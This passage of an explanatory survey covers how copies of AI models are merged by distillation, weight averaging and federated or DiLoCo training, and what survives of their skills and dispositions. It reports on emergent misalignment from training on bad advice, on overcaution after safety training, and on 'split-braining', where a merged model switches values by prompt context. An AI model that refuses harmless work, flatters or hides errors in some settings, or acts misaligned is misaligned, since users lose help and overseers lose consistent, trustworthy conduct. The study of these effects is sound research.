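With the reverse KL divergence, a student that can't match its teacher exactly tends to copy the teacher's most confident behaviour and drop the rest, which may matter more for dispositions than for skills. Suppose a teacher chooses equally between two good answers and the student always gives the first. The divergence is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but it would be infinite if it were weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, because the student never gives the second answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* calls this tendency exactly what transferring capabilities needs. It is less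 obviously right for a disposition that consists partly of rare exceptions, such as usually following a rule but setting it aside in an emergency.

The student writes its own answers because a teacher's recorded answers cover only the situations the teacher encountered, as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains. A student that makes a mistake halfway through a task needs feedback on what to do next, but the teacher may never have made that mistake. However, the student's text can also become unfamiliar to the teacher. KAT-Coder's developers found that this made training unstable on long tasks, so their loss gives each token a weight that depends on how unfamiliar the text has become.

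Developers also differ on whether the student should learn from anything besides its teachers. Xiaomi's standard method adds a reward for correct answers. Solar's and Motif's developers leave rewards out, and Solar's developers say they deliberately gave up the chance for the student to surpass its specialist teachers.

### Recombining specialists that have moved far apart

When the specialists have stayed close to their starting point, merging their weights or fine-tuning a model on their answers recovers most of their gains, according to *Branch and Consolidate*. The researchers, from Kuaishou and several universities, studied a harder case, in which they trained six specialists from a multimodal model with 35 billion weights. Each specialist went through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The six covered instruction following, perception, general reasoning, reasoning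 in a particular field, understanding business material, and using tools to carry out business tasks.

*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the strongest earlier method. The student starts as an average of the specialists. During distillation, the method adds more of a specialist's task vector whenever the student lags in that specialist's subject. The table compares methods by average score and by recovery rate, the share of the specialists' gains that survives.

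| Method | Average score | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 70.10 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7 |
| Weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1 |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 72.95 | 79.8 |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0 |
| Separate specialists | 73.67 | 100 |

The specialists scored only 3.57 points higher than the original student on average, so a one-point difference in score changes recovery by 28 points. Weight averaging has a low recovery figure in the last column even though the averaged model scored just 2.7 points below the specialists. Averaging therefore lost much of the new learning without breaking the model.

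The average gives equal weight to the original student and the six specialists. It kept 74% of the improvement in understanding business material but did worse than the original student at general reasoning and at business tasks with tools. When the researchers moved gradually from the student's weights to each specialist's, understanding of business material improved early, while the other two skills improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. Because each specialist makes up only a seventh of the average, the average is too far from any of them to gain their improvements in those two skills.

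The averaged model was still a much better starting point for distillation. Without averaging, recovery after the main stage of training was 71.4% rather than 91.3%. The researchers attribute this to overlap between the student's and the teacher's predictions. They measured overlap by taking each model's 32 most likely tokens at every position and counting how many appeared on both lists. Averaging raised it for all six specialists, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

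The mathematics of the reverse KL divergence shows why overlap might matter. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each token a raw score $z_v$. The slope of the divergence with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_v} = p(v)\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - D\right],$$

so the push on a token is proportional to the probability that the student already gives it. In the food parcel example, the slope for "five" is −0.55. If the student had given "five" a probability of only 0.01, the divergence would have been more than four times as large, but the slope would have been −0.07, about an eighth as strong. A student learns slowly from a teacher whose preferred tokens it almost never considers. Averaging the weights first can make those tokens likely enough for the teacher's feedback to have an effect.

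Kim and colleagues also found that the starting model strongly affects how much of the teachers' skills a student recovers, and that its benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well distillation will go. By the same reasoning, a disposition the student never shows could be hard to teach this way, even if a teacher has it strongly.

The full recipe also includes a self-teacher, a frozen copy of the averaged model. It supervises questions that the original student could already answer, and it has the same weight in training as each specialist. Removing it reduced recovery from 91.3% to 60.8%, about as large a drop as any other single change caused. The student's divergence from its starting point levelled off at about 0.12 with the self-teacher, but rose past 0.3 and was still growing without it. NVIDIA similarly used an earlier version of the student for Nemotron 3 Ultra, to protect areas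 that no specialist covered. A self-teacher would presumably also preserve existing dispositions, including bad ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

A final stage repaired general reasoning, the one skill that was still far behind. The researchers averaged the student with the general reasoning specialist and distilled again for ten steps, which raised recovery to 97.0%. This second merge risked undoing some of the student's reasoning in its particular field, so they also brought back the specialist in that field as a teacher. The repair took 35 GPU hours, compared with 550 for the main stage. The study covered only skills, not dispositions.

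### How much influence each teacher gets

How much each teacher changes the student depends partly on how the loss is averaged. If it is averaged over all tokens, teachers whose subjects need long answers have more influence. In *Branch and Consolidate*, answers to general reasoning questions averaged 5,500 tokens and answers about perception 1,100. With equal numbers of questions from all six subjects, general reasoning would supply 30% of the tokens and perception 6%. The researchers therefore averaged the loss within each answer, then within each subject, then across subjects. Replacing this with a plain average over tokens lowered recovery by 30.6 points. A safety teacher that mostly gives short refusals would have even less influence under a plain average.

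Besides length, *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies both unequal gaps between the student and its teachers and out-of-date rewards as sources of imbalance. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rescaled each subject's feedback by how much it varied. Most of the benefit came from weakening the feedback on instruction following, and fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well.

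Learning from a teacher in one subject can also undo what the student model learned from a teacher in another, because both change the same weights. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) deals with this by having additional teachers score the same answer. The method gives less weight to tokens on which the teachers disagree and removes the conflicting part of each weight update. This reduced the damage in mathematics, medicine and coding. The method could also have a drawback for dispositions, since copies A and B disagree on exactly the tokens that express their dispositions, and giving those tokens less weight would weaken what the student learns from both.

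### Beam: one copy for work and one for conduct

The most direct case of merging dispositions is Beam, an open model from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers trained from one checkpoint, each the size of the final model, which has 501 billion weights. Reflection trained the agentic teacher for reasoning, coding and long tasks with tools. Its sibling, the alignment teacher, learned to follow a ranked set of principles:

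- **Invariants**, which no instruction may override: safety, and the model's identity as an AI assistant.
- **Commitments**, which the model should always try to keep: accuracy, and following the instructions of developers and users.
- **Defaults**, which apply unless someone asks for something else: helpfulness, including thorough, efficient and consistent answers.

Some of these principles became precise training targets. For accuracy, the alignment teacher answered factual questions from memory and received 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earned more on average than declining only when its chance of being right was above one half. The checkpoint rarely declined at first, so Reflection had to teach it to decline with examples before reinforcement learning could strengthen the behaviour. For safety, a judge rewarded refusing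 or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Five sixths of the safety tasks were harmful requests.

About 58% of the demonstrations used to start the alignment teacher's training also appeared in the agentic teacher's, and Reflection found that this overlap made the later distillation faster. The student began from the same checkpoint and first imitated demonstrations from both programmes, along with answers generated by the two teachers. The student did not match both teachers through imitation alone, so Reflection then used on-policy distillation, with the teachers' probabilities as the only reward.

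For each answer, the system picked a teacher at random with probabilities that depended on the type of task.

| Type of task | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use that mainly needs reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Other tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Following instructions | 50% | 50% |
| Long documents and answers based on a given text | 50% | 50% |
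| Conversation, knowing when to decline, identity and safety | 0% | 100% |

The student wrote eight answers to each task, and the system chose a teacher separately for each answer. With a 50/50 split between the two teachers, the chance that one teacher would score all eight is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.8%, so both teachers scored answers on nearly every task.

Two teachers on one type of task produce a particular kind of compromise. If the agentic teacher supervises a fraction $r$ of the answers, the average loss at a given position is $r\,D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{ag}}) + (1-r)\,D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{al}})$. The probabilities that minimise it are

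$$p(v) \propto q_{\text{ag}}(v)^{\,r}\; q_{\text{al}}(v)^{\,1-r}.$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, the same kind of combination that training on an average reward produces. It therefore favours answers to which both teachers give a reasonable probability, even if neither would usually produce them.

This compromise doesn't arise on tasks that go entirely to one teacher. For most of Beam's training, the student learned to behave like the agentic teacher on some tasks and like the alignment teacher on others.

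### What the merged Beam model kept

The merged model matched or beat its teachers on most of the published comparisons. A dash means that Reflection gives no score.

| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
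| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The last row, AA-Omniscience, comes closest to measuring a disposition. It tests both a model's factual knowledge and whether the model declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. Reflection found that training the alignment teacher to decline taught it no new facts but led to fewer wrong answers. The alignment teacher's large lead over the agentic teacher therefore probably comes from a stronger tendency to decline, which the merged model seems to have kept completely.

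Safety followed a different pattern. Reflection gives the final scores on its own test of conversations, in which the merged model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It describes the earlier stages only as relative changes. Reinforcement learning raised the alignment teacher's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its willingness to answer harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered the first by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage on the same test, working backwards gives these approximate levels:

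| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher before reinforcement learning | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Merged model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

On these figures, the merged model kept roughly two fifths of the teacher's gain in refusing harmful requests and only a sixth of its added overcaution. Many users would prefer the merged model to the teacher because it answers far more harmless questions. But it partly returned to the earlier disposition on tasks where the alignment teacher was the only supervisor. Reflection reported the same reversal in repeated rounds of training.

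The cause is unclear. Beam's loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, the same arrangement that did so badly in *Branch and Consolidate*. Coding tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens while a refusal may take only a few sentences, so the agentic teacher could have had much more influence than the routing table suggests. The student may also have kept habits from the demonstrations it imitated first. Reflection could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the distillation with equal weight for each type of task.

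### Split-braining

A student model with two teachers can do well on both sets of tasks without combining what they know. Suppose copy A supervises every request from a food bank and copy B every request from a clinic. The student could learn one consistent view of fairness that explains both sets of decisions. It could also learn to check whether a prompt looks like it came from a food bank or a clinic and then imitate the matching copy. Both students would have zero training loss, but they might behave very differently at a clinic that gives out food parcels. The training doesn't determine which one the developer gets.

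Reflection calls the second outcome "split-braining", where the merged model acts like one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. To test Beam for this, the team combined features of both teachers' training prompts by placing difficult reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. A split model might fail these tasks because the conversational setting would trigger the alignment teacher's behaviour without the agentic teacher's reasoning ability. Reflection saw no significant drop in performance.

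While writing the tasks, the team also found the opposite problem, that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format. The team had to make a prompt look much more like the alignment teacher's training material before behaviour associated with that teacher appeared. Reflection concludes that some features tied to the agentic teacher's prompts are "relatively deeply ingrained". Reasoning remained intact even when the team strengthened the conversational cues.

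The first finding is about a skill and is reassuring, because the model could still reason when a problem came up in a conversation. The second is about something closer to a disposition. The model's response to an instruction depended on what the rest of the prompt looked like, which is evidence of some split-braining. Reflection gives no scores for either finding, so readers can't tell how often this happened or whether the merged model did it more than its teachers.

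The tests also mainly measured the agentic teacher's skill in the alignment teacher's setting. Dispositions are more at risk in the reverse case, when a long coding task contains a dangerous step, a fact the model doesn't know or an instruction that conflicts with a ranked principle. The student had some guidance for such cases because the alignment teacher's safety training included some tasks with tools, such as those involving dangerous tool calls and hidden malicious instructions. But the student learned ordinary coding tasks only from the agentic teacher.

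Keeping habits in their own contexts can also be the right outcome. Reflection trained the alignment teacher to ask follow-up questions when a customer had left out necessary information, but the habit spread to conversations where the questions were pointless, and the team had to add penalties to stop it. A developer wants some dispositions, such as honesty, to apply everywhere, and others, such as asking for an account number, to apply only where they are relevant. The loss has no term that separates the two, so the developer has to distinguish them through the choice of tasks and teachers.

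### What developers test after merging

Developers compare skills before and after merging in enough detail to find specific losses. Xiaomi published 12 such comparisons for MiMo-V2-Flash. The student matched or beat the best available teacher on eight, but on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, it recovered only about a third of its teacher's advantage. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the teacher for that subject was the student itself before distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* nevertheless describes the method as preserving the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain.

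None of the 12 comparisons measures safety, although one of Xiaomi's teachers specialised in it. A merged model could have lost much of that teacher's caution without changing any result in the table. Beam's evaluation does cover refusals, needless refusals and factual reliability, and human raters preferred the merged model's conversation to that of GLM-5.2, a competing model, in 56.3% of comparisons. But most of these tests present one kind of situation at a time. A model that switched between two sets of values could pass those tests if it recognised each situation correctly.

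To detect the switching, developers would need to present the same choice in different settings. They could ask the model to hide an error during a friendly conversation, during a code review and halfway through an automated task, keep the stakes the same, and compare its decisions with both teachers' decisions. For Beam, the code review answers would be especially informative because the agentic teacher supervised all the ordinary coding, and Reflection's comparison includes no test of that teacher's safety. Distillation can pass on misalignment through answers that look harmless, so a teacher chosen only for its skill may also shape the student's conduct.

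## Is it better to merge copies once, merge them often, or pool their experience?

A developer with ten copies could merge them once at the end of a month, merge them every hour and send the result back to all ten, or train one model on all the data the copies would have used. All three options lie on one scale, the number of training steps the copies take between merges. Pooling the data is at one end of it, because merging after every step is the same as training one model on the pooled data.

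### Merging after every step

Let $F_k(\theta)$ be the loss on copy $k$'s data and $g_k$ its gradient at the current weights $\theta$. Suppose $N$ copies start from $\theta$, have equal amounts of data, and each take one plain gradient step of size $\eta$. Copy $k$ moves to $\theta - \eta g_k$, and the average of the copies is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (\theta - \eta g_k) = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_k.$$

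Averaging the copies' gradients gives exactly the step that a single model would take on all the data together, because the mean of the gradients is the gradient of the mean loss. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) uses the same equivalence for copies with unequal amounts of data, weighting each by its share.

Ten copies that merge after every step are therefore a single learner working in ten places. Whatever one copy learns at a clinic is in the weights that the food bank copy uses for its next decision. Developers routinely train large models in nearly this way. In data-parallel training, many machines hold the same weights, process different examples, and pool their gradients at every step.

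The equivalence holds only for plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by about $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size. If two copies have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, the pooled gradient is 1 and Adam lowers the weight by about $\eta$. Separate Adam steps would lower it in one copy and raise it equally in the other, so the average would not change. Data-parallel training avoids this by averaging the gradients before Adam uses them.

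Once the copies take several steps between merges, each later step starts from weights that the other copies do not share. Let $C_k$ be the curvature of copy $k$'s loss, which describes how its gradient changes as the weights move. After $H$ small steps, copy $k$ is at approximately

$$\theta - \eta H g_k + \eta^2\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,C_k g_k.$$

Averaging the copies and subtracting the result of $H$ pooled steps leaves a gap of

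$$\eta^2\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_k C_k g_k - \bar{C}\,\bar{g}\right],$$

where the bars mark averages over the copies. The gap is zero when $H = 1$. It is also zero when all the copies have the same data, because the term in brackets measures how curvature and gradient vary together from copy to copy. Otherwise it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, at least while the copies stay close enough for the approximation to hold.

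### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues wanted to train models on data that stay on people's phones. Sending a gradient to a server after every step would be far too slow, so they let each phone take many steps first. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy for $E$ passes over its own data, in batches of $B$ examples.
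3. The devices send back their weights, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of examples on each device.

A device with $n$ examples takes $En/B$ steps per round, so $E$ and $B$ control how far apart the copies move. The table shows how many rounds a network needed to recognise handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The researchers divided the images among 100 simulated devices, either at random or so that most devices had only two of the ten digits.

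| Steps between merges | Rounds, random images | Rounds, mostly two digits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626 | 483 |
| 60 | 34 | 350 |
| 300 | 20 | 229 |
| 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

Training longer between merges cut the number of rounds needed by a factor of up to 35 when every device had similar data. When the devices held different digits, the largest reduction was a factor of 2.8, and one setting with five steps between merges needed 1,000 rounds, twice as many as merging after every step.

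Training copies on different data did not always slow progress. The researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role on its own device. Training longer between merges reduced the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41, a larger improvement than when lines were shuffled among the devices. They suspect the improvement was larger because some roles have many lines, which makes extra local training more useful. But with very many passes over the data between merges, progress could stall or reverse.

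Theoretical work on simple, bowl-shaped losses had shown that merging fully trained copies only once can produce a model no better than a single copy, even when all the copies have similar data. In practice, the merged model can be much better. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognize digits, starting from the same random weights and using 600 different images for each. The average of the two networks had a lower loss on the full training set than either one.

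### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, applies this idea to language models. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023 so that computers in distant places could train one model over slow connections. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes its two main controls, the number of copies $M$ and the number of local steps $H$. Each copy trains on its own part of the data for $H$ steps. The system then averages the copies' changes and adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. In simplified form,

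$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta_m - \theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_{\text{outer}}\,v.$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\eta_{\text{outer}} = 1$, this is plain weight averaging. Momentum builds up changes that the copies make round after round and tends to cancel changes that keep reversing. The original study found that momentum produced much better models than plain averaging. With up to eight copies and hundreds of steps between merges, models trained with DiLoCo predicted text about as well as models trained with data-parallel training.

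Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets copies train without waiting for each other. The system divides the model's weights into 24 pieces and merges one piece per step, so each piece merges once every 24 steps. A copy that falls behind or fails can miss some merges and rejoin later. Eight copies matched data-parallel training for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. When the 5-billion-weight model was trained for longer, on a trillion tokens, it averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training. In a simulation of failures among 1.2 million chips, the eight-copy system spent 88% of its time on useful work, while the data-parallel system spent 58%. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes pretraining a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, among participants who do not need to trust each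 other.

Two details of Google's merging rule would matter for dispositions. The rule weights each copy by the number of tokens it has processed times its tokens per step, so a copy that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much, whatever it learned from them. The rule also averages the lengths and directions of the copies' changes separately. This probably helps keep the merged change from becoming too small, because plain averaging of eight perpendicular changes of equal length would produce a change only 35% as long.

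One small experiment had a much worse result. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model with about 550 million weights, using eight copies merged every 100 steps. Pretraining with DiLoCo was stable but ended with a somewhat higher loss. The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice tests after the later stages that taught the model to chat.

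| Pretraining | Later training | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | Data-parallel | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| DiLoCo | DiLoCo | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| DiLoCo | Data-parallel | 24.5 | 24.7 |

Both models pretrained with DiLoCo did no better on these tests than guessing among four answers, which gives 25%. Switching to data-parallel training afterwards did not help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the copies' internal representations drifted apart and that averaging the copies left an incoherent mixture that later training could not repair. But they did not measure the representations, and the higher pretraining loss or badly chosen settings could also have contributed. The Google team reports that its method did not harm later training, so repeated merging does not always cause this failure.

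These studies tested prediction, knowledge, reasoning and image understanding, but none measured a disposition. Most used copies trained on different samples of similar data, and assistants that spend a month in different jobs would be a harder case.

### Drift between copies with different data

Repeated merging can converge to the wrong weights if the copies have different data, and extra rounds do not fix this. In the earlier one-weight example, written here with losses instead of rewards, copy 1's loss is lowest at 0 (curvature 9) and copy 2's at 1 (curvature 1). The combined loss is lowest at 0.1, but the plain average of the two optima is 0.5.

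Each gradient step multiplies a copy's distance from its own optimum by $1 - \eta c_k$, where $c_k$ is its curvature. If the copies take $H$ steps, merge, and repeat until the merged weight stops changing, it settles at

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_k q_k\,\theta_k}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = 1 - (1 - \eta c_k)^H,$$

where $\theta_k$ is copy $k$'s optimum. For $H = 1$, $q_k$ is proportional to the curvature, which gives the best compromise. For very large $H$, every $q_k$ approaches 1, which gives the plain average. The table uses $\eta = 0.01$.

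| Steps between merges | Final weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.432 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Copy 1 has the steeper loss, so it gets close to its optimum within a few dozen steps and then hardly moves, while copy 2 keeps moving towards its own. Longer rounds therefore give copy 2 too much influence. Merging every ten steps barely raises the loss here, but merging every hundred nearly doubles it.

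The simplest correction is to merge more often. McMahan and colleagues suggest reducing local training as the model nears its final state. FedProx, a 2018 method, instead adds a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_k - \theta\|^2$ for moving away from the last merged weights. In the example, a penalty with $\rho = 9$ makes fully trained copies settle at 0.17 instead of 0.50. The penalty reduces drift but doesn't remove it, and it limits how much each copy can learn on its own.

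SCAFFOLD, from 2019, corrects the direction of each local step. In simplified form, copy $k$ replaces its gradient with

$$\nabla F_k(\theta_k) - \nabla F_k(\theta) + \nabla \bar{F}(\theta),$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the average loss and $\theta$ the last merged weights. The second term removes the pull of the copy's own data at the point where the round began, and the third adds the average pull of everyone's data. At the best compromise, the average gradient is zero and the first two terms cancel, so no copy moves. The compromise of 0.1 is then a resting point for any number of local steps, although very long rounds can overshoot it.

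The same reasoning applies to copies with opposed dispositions. For copies A and B in the food parcel example, merging after every plain gradient step amounts to training one model on the average of their rewards. In the earlier calculation, the ideal result of such training chose the arrangement acceptable to both sides 79% of the time. If the copies merge only once, after each has learned to avoid that arrangement, averaging their weights may not recover it. This is a reason to merge early when the developer wants a compromise, but nobody has yet run the experiment on a language model.

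### Bad advice learned together or separately

A July 2026 experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared joint training with merging for emergent misalignment, a disposition towards broadly harmful behaviour. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 14 billion weights. The training data contained about 230,000 tokens of bad material, split equally among insecure code, medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports.

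Nadaf trained one model on all four subjects together. To make the second, Nadaf trained four copies, each on one subject's quarter of the data, and added their weight changes to the starting model. The third learned from the same amount of mixed harmless material, also spread over four subjects. All the training used LoRA adapters.

The main measurement used prewritten answers to 52 questions unrelated to the training. For each question, Nadaf calculated how much training had raised the log-probability of a misaligned answer and of an aligned answer of similar length. The results are in nats, and an increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The figures are large because they add up over every token in an answer.

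| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, learned together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Bad advice, learned separately and merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Harmless material, learned together | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training raised the probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did. The jointly trained model also scored higher than models trained on the full amount of bad data from a single subject, which reached 112 to 121 nats. Nadaf concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects does not dilute its effect.

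The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Harmless training alone produced a rise of 115.2 nats, so most of the effect did not come from the bad advice. The comparison between joint training and merging also reverses on the fuller measure in the last column. There, the merged model shifted further towards misalignment than the jointly trained one, because merging raised the aligned answers much less. Before the run, Nadaf chose the first column as the main measure but also set 47 nats as the size of a meaningful effect, and 12.6 is far below that.

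The models' actual answers did not settle the question either. An AI judge rated 26.9% of the joint model's answers as misaligned, compared with 1.0% after harmless training. Models trained on a single subject averaged 15.4%, but their difference from the joint model was not statistically reliable. A model trained only on code and finance reached 41.0%, higher than the joint model trained on all four subjects.

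The merge may also have been poor. Nadaf added the four changes at full strength, without averaging them or tuning their scale, and the merged model scored below three of the four copies. A better merge could have closed the gap. The experiment used one model and one kind of fine-tuning, and Nadaf trained each copy only once.

Nadaf's explanation is still plausible. Bad medical advice could reflect a problem specific to medicine, but bad advice in four unrelated fields is better evidence about the kind of adviser the model is imitating. A model trained on all four fields can learn one explanation for them, while each separate copy is trained on only one. Nadaf found that, before any training on bad advice, descriptions of a reckless or careful adviser produced similar changes in the model's internal state in all four subjects. When Nadaf blocked changes in these shared directions during that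 training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, although the narrow bad behaviour also disappeared.

This suggests that lessons learned jointly can generalise differently from lessons learned separately and then combined. The secret-word experiment mentioned earlier suggests the same for a skill, because joint training produced an ability that no merge of the separate copies matched. Neither experiment shows whether good lessons would generalise more widely if learned together than if learned apart.

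### Specialists compared with joint reinforcement learning

Developers have much better evidence for skills. They can train one model by reinforcement learning on several subjects at once, or train specialists separately and combine them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) notes that leading developers use both. In October 2026, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* compared the two approaches on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The researchers, at Apple and Duke University, used two sets of three specialists, one covering mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and the other covering three kinds of long task in which the model acts in a simulated environment.

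The table shows recovery rates averaged over the four models and both sets. The last column shows the average change, in points, on subjects with no specialist.

| Route | Recovery (%) | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reinforcement learning | 98.6 | −1.1 |
| Best weight merge | 92.3 | −2.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers | 97.0 | −3.6 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 97.4 | −2.5 |

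Joint training had the highest recovery and the least damage elsewhere, but its lead over distillation was small and varied between models. Weight merging depended much more on the model and the set of specialists. It recovered 99.0% of the gains in the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, compared with 87.3% in the smallest one. It also did worse with the three environment specialists (87.9%) than with the more varied set (96.6%).

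The third row is the closest test of pooling the copies' experience after separate training. The specialists' records were nearly as useful as their weights and live feedback. For the 8-billion-weight model with the first set of specialists, fine-tuning on the records took 26 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate them, while on-policy distillation took 383.

However, the researchers kept only successful records, and recovery was 6.5 to 7 percentage points lower without this filter. A program can check whether a database query works but not whether food parcels went to the right family, so a developer who pools records of different dispositions would need another way to decide which ones to keep.

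Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, using Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The five specialist models covered mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. The averages below are over eight tests, including IFBench for instruction following and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

| Route | Average, 4B | IFBench, 4B | Average, 8B | AIME 2026, 8B |
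|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 14.6 |
| Separate specialists | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 39.9 |
| Adding task vectors | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 43.3 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 |

Merging, joint training and distillation had similar average scores but differed in how they compared with each specialist. Merging and joint training both beat the mathematics specialist but fell well short of the instruction-following one. Distillation stayed close to every specialist and rarely surpassed any of them by much.

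Wu and colleagues trace this to how the subjects relate. Training in mathematics also improved science, and their task vectors pointed in slightly similar directions, while the instruction-following vector was nearly perpendicular to all the others. This fits the earlier arithmetic of shared and individual changes. The researchers scaled the five vectors by 0.6 and added them, so a change that only one specialist made keeps 60% of its size, while one that three specialists share grows to 180%. The merged models kept 57% and 66% of the gain on IFBench. Instruction following also lagged in joint training, but there it was because it made up only 19% of the examples and practice in the other subjects did not help it.

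A disposition that only one copy learns is like instruction following in these tests. Merging may dilute it, and joint training may include too few examples of it. If several copies learn the same disposition from different work, merging and joint training could both strengthen it, though Wu and colleagues tested only skills.

### Storage, order and forgetting

Joint training takes the least compute if no specialists exist yet. For the 4-billion-weight model, Wu and colleagues used 3,042 GPU-hours for joint training and 5,220 to train five specialists. Merging those specialists then took almost no compute, while distilling them took another 741 GPU-hours. But separate training lets teams work independently. If one team changes its part of a joint run, the whole run may need retuning.

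A developer could also train one model on the subjects in sequence. *Open-MOPD* gives the example of Nemotron-Cascade, which has a separate stage of reinforcement learning for each subject. This needs only one copy at a time, but a later stage can damage what the model learned in an earlier one. In Wu and colleagues' smaller model, training for instruction following alone lowered the tool-use score by 9.8 points, and the damage grew as training continued. A model trained on tool use first could therefore lose some of that skill when it is later trained on instruction following.

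The order also matters when a developer merges copies one after another. If the developer averages copies A and B equally, then does the same with the result and copy C, the final model is a quarter A, a quarter B and half C. With ten copies, the last has a share of 50% and the first two about 0.2% each. The developer can correct this in plain averaging by giving the $k$-th copy a share of $1/k$ when it joins. More complicated methods have no correction this simple. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that merged three specialists in two stages with spherical interpolation. The team tried every order and kept the best. With ten copies merged one after another, there would be about 1.8 million orders to try.

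The routes also differ in how much the model forgets. Wu and colleagues found no loss in two untrained skills, factual recall and reasoning over long documents. The October comparison found that every route reduced average performance on untrained subjects, and fine-tuning on recorded answers reduced it most. These tests covered only skills, so a developer would have to check separately for lost caution or honesty.

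Merging needs only the copies' weights, not the data they trained on, so it suits private data on phones, but it does not guarantee privacy. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model based on word counts, a single update can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

Keeping every copy also takes a lot of storage. A task vector is as large as the model itself, so twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each take up about six terabytes in total at two bytes per weight. Zeng and colleagues reduce this by replacing a collection of task vectors with a smaller set of mixtures. In some tests, half as many vectors worked better than the full set, and a quarter as many retained up to 97% of the performance.

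A developer who merges often doesn't need to store the copies' separate weights after each round, but discarding them leaves no record of what each copy contributed. If one of ten assistants turns out to favour whoever flatters it, a developer who kept all ten task vectors can leave out that assistant's vector and merge the rest again. After a month of hourly merges, the fault has influenced every copy's later training, and there is no single vector left to remove.

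## Could parallel lives be folded into one coherent set of values?

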